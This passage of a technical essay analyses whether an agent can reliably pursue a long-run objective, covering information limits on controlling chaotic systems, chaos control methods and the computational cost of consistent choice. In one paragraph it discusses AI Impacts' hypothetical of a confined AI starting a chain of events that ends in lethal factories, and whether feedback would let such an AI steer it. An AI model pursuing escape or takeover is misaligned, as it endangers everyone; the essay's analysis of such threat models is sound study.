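Disturbances add new errors at every step. Suppose each bounce also knocks the ball up to 0.1 mm off course. With the six-way sensor, a ball within *C* mm of the path will be within 5*C*/6 + 0.1 mm of it after the next bounce. This limit settles at 0.6 mm, however many bounces follow. With a five-way sensor, the errors would keep accumulating, so the sensor must distinguish at least six possibilities.

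*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that six are still enough when disturbances have no upper limit, as long as very large ones are rare enough. Every so often, the paper's controller uses a reading only to check whether the state is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the state, then starts narrowing the range again. The average error stays bounded, although single errors can be large.

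Forecasting the same ball for 100 bounces without touching it takes the same total information, about 232 bits. But the forecaster needs all of it at the start, in a single measurement accurate to 70 digits, far finer than the Planck length. The player collects it over 100 readings, each of which has to distinguish at most six possibilities. The forecaster would also have to know about every future knock in advance, whereas the player can respond to each one after it happens. The player still has to predict one bounce ahead, which requires knowing how quickly errors grow and what a push does.

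In a system with many variables, errors grow in some directions and shrink in others. An agent needs enough bits to cover the combined growth in all the growing directions, and none for those that shrink. Nair, Evans and colleagues study systems whose growth factors vary in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. Close to a steady state, a smooth system behaves almost as if its growth factors were constant, so the same requirement applies there.

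### Controlling chaos with small pushes

Sensitivity can also reduce the effort needed for control, because small pushes have large effects. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) turned this into a practical method. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes their work as in the spirit of John von Neumann, who had hoped in the early days of computing that people would learn to control whatever parts of the weather were too unstable to predict.

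A chaotic system typically passes close to infinitely many cycles that it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. All of these cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away from any that it approaches. The method keeps it on one of them:

1. Record the system for long enough to find places where it nearly repeats itself. These reveal the cycles, even if nobody knows the equations.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best performance, such as the one on which a chemical reactor makes the most product.
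3. Measure how quickly errors grow and shrink near that cycle, and how far the cycle moves when one of the system's settings changes slightly.
4. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
5. Change the setting by just enough that, on the next round, the system lands on a path that leads back to the cycle. Correct it again on every later round.

The chaotic sequence produced by repeatedly replacing *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) is a simple example. If *x* is exactly 0.75, it stays there, which is the shortest possible cycle. If *x* is slightly off, its distance from 0.75 roughly doubles at each step and it moves to the other side of 0.75. Suppose an agent can change the multiplier 4 to anything from 3.9 to 4.1. When *x* is 0.755, a multiplier of 4 would make the next number 0.7399, about twice as far from 0.75. If the agent raises the multiplier to 4.053 for that step, the next number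 is 0.7497 instead.

The multiplier has to change by about 10.7 times the distance between *x* and 0.75, so the agent can act only when *x* is within about 0.009 of 0.75. The uncontrolled sequence is that close about 1.4% of the time, so the average wait is about 70 steps. After that, tiny corrections are enough. If the agent could change the multiplier by only a tenth as much, the wait would be about ten times longer.

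Ott and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the Hénon map, a standard chaotic system with two variables. They also tested the effect of noise. Noise that always stays well below what the controller can correct does no harm. An occasional large disturbance throws the system off its cycle, and the controller has to wait for the system to return. If this happens often, the method doesn't work.

Ott's encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos* (2006) lists successful experiments on mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions. In 1990 William Ditto and colleagues controlled a chaotically moving metal ribbon by adjusting a magnetic field. They could switch it between two cycles at will, without a model of the ribbon. In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues used carefully timed electrical pulses to restore a regular beat in rabbit heart tissue after a drug had disturbed it.

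Ott also describes targeting, in which an agent uses a system's sensitivity to small changes to reach a distant state quickly. A push grows at the same rate as an error. If that rate is fivefold per step, a push of a millionth of the distance to the target is enough when made nine steps in advance.

In 1982 NASA scientists wanted to meet a comet that was due in 1985. A new launch would have been expensive, but an old probe already in space had a little fuel left. Robert Farquhar and colleagues found a complicated orbit on which small firings of the probe's engine, amplified by the gravity of the Earth and the Moon, led to a very close pass of the Moon that flung the probe towards the comet. Without chaos in its motion, the probe would not have had enough fuel. But the navigators couldn't fire the engine once and wait, because navigation errors grow as fast as the effects of deliberate pushes.

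### Pushing the weather

In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun tried a similar idea on Lorenz's three-variable model of the atmosphere. Its state circles one of two centres and switches to the other at irregular times. The researchers treated one simulation as the real weather and gave a simulated forecaster only imperfect measurements of it. Whenever a switch was forecast, the forecaster made a small change to the "real" state, which kept it circling the chosen centre. With longer-range forecasts, the changes could be less than 3% of the size of the measurement errors. Such small changes were enough partly because the forecaster combined many measurements, and partly because the state only had to stay on one side rather than follow an exact path.

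Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) used a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring, like weather stations around a circle of latitude. They reduced the number of extreme events in 100-year simulations by making small changes when forecasts predicted extreme values.

In these simulations, a researcher can change a variable without supplying the energy that a real change would need. Warming a block of real air 100 km wide, 100 km long and 1 km deep by one degree takes about 10<sup>16</sup> joules, which a large power station would need more than four months to produce. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but that anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their inputs every day as new uncertainties grew. Nobody yet knows whether small, well-placed pushes could redirect a real storm.

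### When control fails

The simplest obstacle is having no way to act, as when a pinball is bouncing between the discs, out of the flippers' reach. Pushes can also be too weak. Suppose the player can move the ball by at most *U* per bounce, and disturbances can move it by at most *B*. Even with perfect measurements, the player can be sure of keeping the ball near its intended path only if it is already within (*U* − *B*)/4 of that path. Further away, the worst disturbances can make the error grow faster than the player can correct it. With pushes of up to 1 mm and disturbances of up to 0.1 mm, the limit is 0.225 mm.

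The same formula covers an opponent who chooses the disturbances. If the opponent's pushes are much weaker than the player's, the player can still hold the ball near the path, however clever the opponent is. If the opponent's pushes are just as strong, no starting distance from the path is safe. Opponents can also interfere with the measurements or change the system faster than the agent can respond, so an agent that can control a chaotic machine might not be able to control another agent.

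Delayed measurements can be just as damaging. If each measurement takes *k* bounces to reach the player, any error grows by a factor of 5<sup>*k*</sup> before the player can respond to it. Even if the measurements are otherwise perfect and there is no limit on the player's pushes, disturbances of up to 0.1 mm can lead to a distance from the path of as much as 0.1 × (5<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1)/4 mm.

| Delay, in bounces | Growth of an error during the delay | Largest distance from the path |
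| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm |
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 mm |
| 2 | 25 | 3.1 mm |
| 4 | 625 | 7.8 cm |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1.2 km |

A ball moving at a metre per second crosses the 5 cm gap between two discs in a twentieth of a second. A person who takes a fifth of a second to react is four bounces late, so the ball could be 7.8 cm off course, far more than the 2 cm radius of a disc. A machine that reacts in a few thousandths of a second could keep the error below a millimetre without being any better at long forecasts. This is what Branwen meant by substituting speed for prediction.

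*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes how to control systems that move as fast as the controller by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. This gives the controller more time, but the correction then depends on an older measurement whose errors have had longer to grow.

An agent can sometimes change a system so that errors stop growing. A pendulum stood on end normally falls over, but it stays up if a motor vibrates its pivot up and down quickly enough, and the motor can do this without any measurements. For a 10 cm pendulum whose pivot moves 1 cm each way, about 23 vibrations a second are enough.

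Missing measurements are another problem, even if the rest are perfect. Minero and colleagues show that the average squared error grows without limit if the loss rate exceeds a critical value. When errors grow fivefold per step, that value is only 4%, because each lost measurement multiplies the squared error by 25. The ball would still be near the path most of the time, but rare runs of losses would send it so far away that the average would keep rising.

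Feedback is also useless if the agent can't act again. Someone who throws a ball into the discs from outside the machine has to forecast its whole path. An agent making an irreversible decision, such as letting a species die out, also has to forecast the consequences, although it may be able to limit some of them later.

### When long-range forecasts are worth having

Agents that can adjust later still benefit from forecasts, but mostly from short-range ones. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021), the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen model an agent that adapts to a changing environment. They find that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even if adjusting is expensive and the agent cares a great deal about a very uncertain distant future.

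A simple model of the same kind shows why. Suppose the dispatcher chooses how many vans to run each year. Having *n* vans too many or too few costs her *n*<sup>2</sup>, and changing the size of the fleet by *n* vans costs *cn*<sup>2</sup>. If she plans for an endless future without discounting, the forecast for each year affects this year's fleet by a fraction *ρ* as much as the forecast for the year before, where *ρ* is the smaller solution of

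*cρ*<sup>2</sup> − (2*c* + 1)*ρ* + *c* = 0.

With *c* = 1, *ρ* is about 0.38, so forecasts more than a few years ahead hardly matter. If changing the fleet is ten times as expensive, *ρ* rises to 0.73, but the forecast for ten years ahead still has only about 4% of the influence of this year's. As *c* grows without limit, *ρ* approaches 1, and a dispatcher who can never change her fleet has to give every future year the same weight.

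When errors grow quickly, long forecasts also let an agent make corrections early, while a small push is enough. A correction that takes a 1 mm push now will take 5 mm after the next bounce and 25 mm after the one after that. In Miyoshi and Sun's simulations, looking further ahead made smaller pushes possible. An agent with strong, fast controls has less need of long forecasts.

### Long-run objectives in a chaotic world

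An objective can cover centuries without requiring a forecast of them. A town that wants to stay dry for 200 years can't know when the floods will come, but it can watch the river, repair its banks and raise them if floods get worse, as long as it has the money and starts work early enough. Objectives like this require reaching a condition and maintaining it. If some failures are irreversible, the agent can aim to stay well away from them, just as the player has to keep the ball within the distance at which corrections still work.

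Chaos rules out objectives that depend on choosing an act today for its exact distant effects. Nobody can choose where to plant a tree so that rain will fall on Moscow on a particular afternoon 200 years from now. AI Impacts gives the example of a confined AI that says something to make a listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events that ends in factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee such a chain in detail. But an AI that could watch what happened and speak again wouldn't have to foresee the whole chain at the start.

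Successful control also makes the distant future depend less on the starting state. With the six-way sensor, the pinball ends up within about 0.6 mm of the path whether it started 1 mm or 6 mm away. The player doesn't need to know how the first push will affect the hundredth bounce, because later pushes will have removed almost all of that effect by then.

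## Can an agent with limited computation make all its choices serve one objective?

An agent with limited computation can make all its choices serve one objective if the objective is a sum of separate parts, one for each decision, and the decisions don't compete for the same budget. For many other objectives, it can't do this perfectly unless P equals NP. It can still serve some of these well, but only by making choices that look inconsistent to an outside observer. Premise 5 therefore holds for only some objectives.

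### What consistency demands

In expected utility theory, an agent is consistent if it always picks the option with the highest expected utility, judged by a single objective. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954, showed that this amounts to obeying a short list of axioms. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and its rankings must not be circular. If two options give the same result whenever it rains, that result must not affect which one the agent prefers.

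People break these rules when they make related choices separately, which economists call choice bracketing. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way.

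Two choices with two options each have only four combinations, so anyone who thinks to add them up can find this mistake. Fifty linked choices of this kind have about a million billion.

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that even ranking all the options takes too much computation. In their example, a shopper with ten goods has 1,024 bundles to rank, which they say could take 102,247,563 comparisons. But that figure is the number of ways to rank ten single items, allowing ties. The bundles form 523,776 pairs, and merge sort could rank them with at most 9,217 comparisons. If each good has its own value and a bundle is worth the total, ten numbers are enough to rank every bundle. Choosing consistently becomes computationally demanding when the value of one good depends on what else is in the basket, or when a budget turns the choice into a knapsack problem.

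Defenders of the theory often reply that people needn't calculate anything, because the theory claims only that they choose as if they did. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if someone's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, that person has solved it, however they arrived at those choices.

### How people handle hard choices

People don't solve such problems reliably, as the steep drop in success on harder knapsack instances showed, but they do much better than random search. In the ten-item example of Bossaerts and colleagues, there are 82 ways to fill the knapsack until nothing more fits. Someone who tried these at random would need about 245 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding the best one, so listing all 82 would be quicker. (Bossaerts and colleagues say 400 attempts, which doesn't match their own figure of one chance in 82 per attempt.) The participants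 usually began with the items that offered the most value per unit of weight, and many then revised their choice in a way that resembled branch-and-bound.

They also worked longer on harder instances, though they may not have recognised these in advance. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of such research and concludes that people don't appear to decide beforehand how much effort to put into a hard problem. Early brain signals don't correlate with measures of an instance's difficulty either. People approach hard problems in many different ways, so they can gain a lot by sharing what they find, and Bossaerts reports that some kinds of market are very effective at helping them do this.

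### Which objectives an agent can serve perfectly

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which objectives a consistent agent could have if it also had to decide in a reasonable time. The agent faces *n* decisions and can combine any option in one with any option in another, so no budget restricts its choices. The options are lotteries whose results may be correlated. A way of choosing is tractable if the time it takes grows only polynomially with the length of the list of options. Fifty decisions with two options each give a list of only 100 options but about a million billion combinations.

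Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric objectives, for which it makes no difference if the results of two decisions change places. An investor's objective is symmetric if a dollar from one company is as good as a dollar from another. If P differs from NP, a consistent agent with a symmetric objective can choose tractably only if the objective is a sum of separate parts:

*u*(*x*) = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>).

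Suppose the investor cares only about her total income. One dollar from each of two companies is then as good as two dollars from one of them. If each company also contributes separately to her objective, a second dollar from the same company must be worth as much as the first. She must therefore be risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average income, not how much it varies.

Camara proves the theorem with reductions from puzzles in which each rule involves two switches and the aim is to satisfy either as many rules as possible or as few as possible. A simpler reduction works for the investor. From each company, she chooses a red bond or a blue one. A lottery picks a pair of rival companies, then a colour, and bonds of that colour from those two companies pay $1 each. She gets $2 or nothing if she holds the same colour from both rivals, and $1 for certain if she holds different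 colours.

Her average income is $1 whatever she does, so a risk-neutral investor can choose colours without thinking. A risk-averse investor wants as many rival pairs as possible to have different colours. If three companies are all rivals of each other, at most two of the three pairs can differ. With many companies, finding the best colouring is the maximum cut problem, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. (For an investor who likes risk, we can make the lottery pay on one rival's red bond and the other's blue one, which gives the same problem.)

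Real firms face decisions of this kind. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara, 2020) describes an insurer that values the logarithm of its total funds and decides which contracts to accept. A contract that pays out after a wildfire is riskier if the insurer has already sold many others that would pay out after the same fire, so the insurer can't judge any contract properly without considering the rest.

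### Location, sunscreen and coats

Some objectives don't treat all decisions alike. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live, how much sunscreen to buy, and how many winter coats to buy. Sunscreen doesn't directly affect the value of a coat, but the value of each depends on where she lives. She can't decide how many coats to buy first, because a shortage of sunscreen might keep her from living in a sunny city, and then she would need a coat.

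She can instead work out the best amount of sunscreen for each possible location, then the best number of coats for each, and then compare the locations. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, because it combines bracketing with dynamic programming. With ten locations and twenty products that each come in ten possible amounts, she has to consider 2,000 pairs of a location and an amount of one product, and then compare ten locations, instead of checking all 10<sup>21</sup> combinations.

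To describe how entangled an objective is, Camara draws a network with a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact directly. In the example, location is linked to sunscreen and coats, but those two are not linked to each other. The network's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all linked to one another, that we can produce by deleting dots or merging linked pairs. A merged dot keeps the links of both. The Hadwiger number is 2 for the consumer, however many products depend on her location. For a risk-averse investor who cares about total income, every pair of decisions is linked, so it equals the number of decisions, *n*.

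An objective is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Camara's second theorem is that a consistent agent can choose tractably only if its objective is Hadwiger separable.

A third theorem is the converse, that without a budget an agent can always maximise a Hadwiger separable objective tractably by dynamic bracketing. That can't be right in general if NP-hard problems are intractable. Suppose a retailer has a shop at every crossing in a grid of streets, and what each shop should sell depends on what its neighbours sell. The lines between neighbours don't cross, so the network's Hadwiger number is at most 4. But in 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest-energy state of magnets on a flat grid is NP-hard if an outside magnetic field also acts on them, though it takes only polynomial time without the field. The problem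 with the field can be rewritten as a choice of lotteries for the shops, with the field as each shop's own preference for one product over another. Dynamic bracketing needs a stronger condition, that a few decisions at a time separate the others into independent groups, as location separates sunscreen from coats.

### What the theorems assume

The first theorem needs only P ≠ NP. The second needs a stronger assumption, a version of the exponential time hypothesis that lets an algorithm use a short hint prepared in advance for each input size. A fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT refutes this version even if it uses no hints, so the second theorem lost its support when OpenAI and Anthropic announced their faster 3-SAT algorithms in October 2026. In April 2026, Camara's website listed the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*, so its latest known status predates the announcement.

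Most of the theorem can still be defended. Camara shows that a consistent, tractable agent whose objective has Hadwiger number *d* could solve any of the two-switch puzzles with *d* switches in time polynomial in *n*. If *d* grows as √*n*, or any other fixed power of *n*, this would be a polynomial-time method with hints for an NP-hard problem. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, and the new algorithms don't provide one. A version of the Stearns–Hunt conjecture that allows hints would rule out such an agent even if *d* grew only as (log *n*)<sup>1.01</sup>. The question remains open for a narrow range of objectives just above the logarithmic limit.

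### Why a capable agent may look inconsistent

An agent whose objective is intractable might settle for a good result instead of the best one. Camara's fourth theorem shows that, for many objectives, no way of choosing can be tractable, consistent with expected utility theory, and guaranteed to achieve some fixed share of the best possible payoff, such as a tenth, however many decisions there are. Any two of these properties are possible together, so Camara calls the result a trilemma.

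Suppose an investor's utility is the square root of her total income. Each of 100 companies offers her a choice between a private bond and a shared one. Exactly one of 102 equally likely events will happen. Each company's private bond pays $1 in a single event, which is different for each company. Every shared bond pays $1 if either of the two remaining events happens.

A shared bond is twice as likely to pay as a private one, so an investor who brackets her choices buys 100 shared bonds. She receives $100 with a probability of 2/102, so her expected utility is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.2. One shared bond and 99 private ones would have paid her $1 in 101 of the 102 events, for an expected utility of 0.99. With 10,000 companies, bracketing would earn her only about 2% of the best possible expected utility. Camara shows that any consistent and tractable agent who prefers more money has this weakness,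 because it must judge the bonds of some large group of companies one at a time.

An investor who follows a greedy rule avoids the trap. She goes through the companies in order and each time picks the bond that adds most to what she already has, as if it were her last choice. For the first company, she picks the shared bond. In units of 1/102, a second shared bond would add 2 × (√2 − 1), or 0.83, by raising her income from $1 to $2 in two events, while a private bond would add 1 by paying in a new event. She therefore picks private bonds from then on and ends up with the best possible portfolio.

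The greedy rule isn't always this successful, but it guarantees at least half of the best payoff for any objective that never falls as income rises and has diminishing returns. At each company, the rule gains at least as much as it would have by choosing the best portfolio's bond for that company. Because of diminishing returns, adding the whole best portfolio to the finished greedy one would gain no more than the rule gained in total. The best portfolio is therefore worth at most twice the greedy portfolio.

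No ordinary objective explains the greedy rule's choices. The rule behaves as if each company mattered infinitely more than the next, which breaks the axiom that preferences change smoothly with probabilities. An agent can also run the greedy rule alongside any consistent, tractable rule and keep the better result. It then never does worse than the consistent rule and sometimes does much better, but its apparent objective changes with the available options.

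The trilemma assumes that NP-hard problems remain intractable even with hints. Camara's proof uses a step from the second theorem. Only a weaker version of that step holds, but it is enough for the conclusion.

So how consistently an agent chooses is poor evidence of how well it serves its real objective, and inconsistent choices are also poor evidence that it has no stable objective. This undermines the step from premise 3 to premise 5 if "serve" means "achieve a good result". But the guarantees concern the worst menu of options, and a consistent agent might rarely meet one like the 100 bonds.

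In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara answers the common objection that tractability shouldn't be judged by worst cases. Suppose an algorithm solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and, if it hadn't finished, accept something worse than the best choice. This person always decides in time, but is irrational under expected utility theory, which requires the best choice in every case. Camara concludes that we should relax the definition of rationality rather than that of tractability.

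### What a finite record can show

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Camara's. They prove that if a finite record of a consumer's purchases at various prices is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising one that is easy to maximise. Limits on computation therefore have no detectable consequences in such a record.

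When goods can be bought in any quantity, as flour can, a shopper's consistent choices can be explained by an objective that is easy to maximise. This follows from a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Each purchase reveals only that the shopper liked that basket at least as well as the others she could have afforded. From a consistent record of purchases, Afriat's method builds a utility function that is the lowest of several linear functions, one for each purchase. Finding the best affordable basket for this function is a linear program, so it is in P. The shopper's actual objective might be far more complicated, but this simpler function explains the same purchases.

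The results don't conflict, because Camara's agent has to choose correctly from every possible menu, of every size. Camara points out that an algorithm can memorise the best choice from each menu on any finite list, so requiring tractability never restricts an agent's choices on such a list. The settings also differ. Echenique and colleagues consider purchases within a budget, without risk, whereas Camara's agent also chooses between lotteries, and enough of those choices would identify its objective.

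This limits the reply that Bossaerts and colleagues make to the "as if" defence. They are right that someone who always chose optimally would have solved an intractable problem. But economists observe only a finite number of choices, and a shopper who made those choices may have been solving an easy problem.

### The cost of coherent beliefs

Expected utility also requires probabilities, and these have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the dispatcher has three suppliers and thinks, for each pair, that there is an 80% chance exactly one of the two will be late. Any two of these judgements are compatible, but all three together are not, because at most two of the three pairs can have exactly one late supplier in any outcome. If she paid 80 cents for a bet on each pair that returns $1 when exactly one of the two is late, she would spend $2.40 and get back at most $2.

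With *n* facts there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible outcomes. A set of probability judgements is coherent if some assignment of probabilities to those outcomes matches every judgement. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an assignment with at most *k* + 1 positive probabilities can match any *k* coherent judgements, so a short list of outcomes and their probabilities can prove coherence. It is NP-hard because any 3-SAT puzzle can be turned into a set of judgements that each of its rules is 100% likely to hold, and these judgements are coherent exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

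An agent can avoid this check by deriving all its probabilities from a single model, such as a belief network, which is coherent by construction. But Cooper proved that computing the probability of a particular event from a belief network is NP-hard in general. The agent may therefore have to wait a long time for some answers, and if it instead answers each question quickly and separately, it risks contradicting itself.

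### One objective, several decision-makers

In the cases so far, a single agent makes all the decisions with all the information. A firm with several offices, or a machine with parts in different places, may have one objective but no single point where all its information arrives in time.

Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein studied this problem in 2002 using decentralised POMDPs, in which several agents share one objective but each receives only its own signals. They proved that planning over a finite horizon, which is PSPACE-complete for a single agent, is NEXP-complete for two or more. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Some of these problems are known not to be in P, so planning for two or more agents isn't in P either, whether or not P equals NP.

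Their proof resembles questioning two people in separate rooms about a tiled floor. Each person is given the row and column of one square and must name its tile. If both are given the same square, their answers must be the same, and if they are given neighbouring squares, their tiles must match according to fixed rules. With 20 binary digits for the row and 20 for the column, the floor has about a trillion squares. Since neither person knows what the other was asked, they can be sure of passing only if they agreed beforehand on a valid design for the whole floor. A single person who heard both questions could simply make up two matching tiles.

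A single agent can plan from the probabilities it assigns to the possible current states. Separated agents need more than this, because each one's best action depends on what the others will do, and that depends on signals it hasn't seen. If they could share every signal instantly and without using any resources, they could plan as a single agent.

No signal travels faster than light, so two distant parts of an agent can't take account of each other's latest observations.

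| One-way distance | Shortest delay | Steps at a billion per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 67 million |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 billion |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 0.2 to 1.3 trillion |
| Earth to the nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Errors keep growing during the delay, as they do in pinball. If an error at the nearest star doubled every year, it would grow more than 300-fold before a correction could arrive from Earth.

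Distant parts of an agent can still agree on a policy in advance, but it will usually achieve less than a joint decision would. Suppose two colonies, years apart by radio, each independently have an even chance of owning a spare part that a third colony needs now. The part is worth 10 units to the third colony, and sending it uses up 1 unit. If the two colonies could confer in time, they would send exactly one part whenever either had one, for an average gain of 0.75 × 9, or 6.75. Since they can't, their best policy is for each to send a part if it has one. This gains only 6.5 on average, because a quarter of the time they send two parts when one would do.

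The size of this loss depends on the objective. If the objective is a sum of the values of what happens in each place, and nothing done in one place affects another, each part of the agent can decide alone without any loss. Maximising the total welfare of colonies around distant stars could be an objective of this kind. Ensuring that at least one colony survives is not, because how much risk each colony should take depends on how safe the others are.

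## How should an agent choose when finding the best choice costs too much?

An agent should keep looking for better options only while further search is worth the time and computation it takes, and then take the best option it has found. It can do this without giving up a fixed objective. For example, the dispatcher can always prefer the shorter of two routes she knows without searching for the shortest one possible.

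### When to stop searching

Suppose an agent can choose from an enormous number of plans whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It learns nothing about a plan's value until it examines the plan, which costs 0.0001. The best of *n* plans has an expected value of *n*/(*n* + 1), so an agent that has to fix *n* in advance should maximise

*n*/(*n* + 1) − 0.0001*n*.

The *n*th plan adds 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)) to the expected value of the best. This gain is slightly more than the search cost of 0.0001 for the 99th plan and slightly less for the 100th, so the agent should examine 99. The best of them has an expected value of 0.99, or about 0.98 after search costs. If there were 10<sup>20</sup> plans, examining them all would cost 10<sup>16</sup> and raise the expected value of the best by about 0.01.

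An agent that can decide after each plan whether to continue does slightly better. If its best plan so far is worth *z*, the next one will beat it with probability 1 − *z*, by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. The expected gain from evaluating one more plan is therefore (1 − *z*)<sup>2</sup>/2, which falls to 0.0001 when *z* is about 0.986. So the agent should take the first plan worth at least about 0.986.

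Now suppose the values have a heavy tail, meaning that very high values are rare but not negligible. For any *x* above 1, the chance that a plan is worth more than *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>. Half the plans are worth less than 1.42, but one in a million is worth more than 1,000.

| | Evenly spread values | Heavy tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best number to examine, if fixed in advance | 99 | about 79 million |
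| Expected value of the best plan found | 0.99 | about 15,700 |
| The same, after search costs | 0.98 | about 7,850 |
| Result of stopping at 99, after search costs | 0.98 | about 18 |
| Value at which to stop, if deciding along the way | 0.986 | 10,000 |
| Average number examined by that rule | 71 | 100 million |
| Average result of that rule, after search costs | 0.986 | 10,000 |

Stopping after 99 plans loses almost nothing when values are evenly spread, but with the heavy tail it gives up more than 99% of what the agent could have gained. An agent that mistook the heavy-tailed values for evenly spread ones would do even worse. It would accept the first plan, since every plan is worth more than 0.986, and get 2 on average.

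*Selecting Computations* (2014) proves a general limit on how long it makes sense to search. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to know everything that computation could reveal) divided by the cost of each computation. With evenly spread values, perfect information is worth at most 1, so the expected number is at most 10,000, however many plans there are. With the heavy tail and an endless supply of plans, there is no highest value, so the theorem gives no limit.

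### Counting the cost of thought

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people take the first option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5, which is called her aspiration level. If every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

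An aspiration level saves work only if it is low enough. Finding a plan worth at least 0.986 requires examining about 71 plans, but finding one worth at least 0.999999 requires examining about a million. Meeting a high enough standard can be as hard as finding the optimum, as Shalizi suspected of economic planning.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested setting the standard by accounting for the utility lost through deliberation. He called ordinary expected utility maximisation Type I rationality, and maximisation that also subtracts this loss Type II. The threshold of 0.986 is Type II rational because it comes from comparing the benefit of another look with the utility lost by taking it.

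Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this comparison to individual steps of reasoning. As *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision if the agent performs it and then continues as well as possible, minus the computation's cost. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop deliberating and act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes deliberation as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one action that ends deliberation.

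This value is hard to calculate because it assumes that the agent "continues as well as possible". Suppose the dispatcher's usual route is worth $10. A shortcut over two bridges is worth $20 if both are open and nothing otherwise. Each bridge independently has an even chance of being open, and she can phone to ask about either for $1. The shortcut is worth $5 on average, and learning that one bridge is open would raise that only to $10, no better than the usual route. If she treats each call as her last, she won't make any. But if she asks about one bridge, and about the other only if the first is open, she has a one in four chance of gaining $10. That is worth $2.50 on average, and the calls cost $1.50 on average, so this plan gains her $1.

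Many practical systems use the short-sighted rule because it takes little computation. *Selecting Computations* notes that the rule tends to stop too early, and proves that it never continues when the best policy would stop.

### Choosing a program in advance

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that Type II rationality still asks too much, because working out the best way to think about a decision can be harder than the decision itself. They propose judging programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in the same environments:

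*l*<sub>opt</sub> = arg max<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**).

Here *L*<sub>*M*</sub> is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on that machine in the environments **E**. *V* already reflects any loss from slow computation, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that always finds the perfect move is therefore far from bounded-optimal if it takes so long that it loses every game on time.

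Their main example is a machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and are right 20%, 50% and 70% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The most accurate method finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it sorts 21% correctly. The 5-second method sorts 25% correctly, and running several methods in sequence does no better.

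With 40 methods, there are over a trillion selections to compare, but Russell and Subramanian show that dynamic programming finds the best sequence in roughly a million steps. In their simulations, the best sequence outperformed the best single method by about 7% on the same hardware.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same standard to people, under the name resource rationality. A heuristic is resource-rational if, of all those a brain can run, it gives the highest expected utility after a deduction for the time and mental effort it uses. They suggest that people needn't calculate this themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already equipped them with good heuristics for most decisions.

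### Deciding how long to think

In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox. This is difficult because deciding how long to think also takes thought, so the agent must decide how much thought to give that decision, and so on without end.

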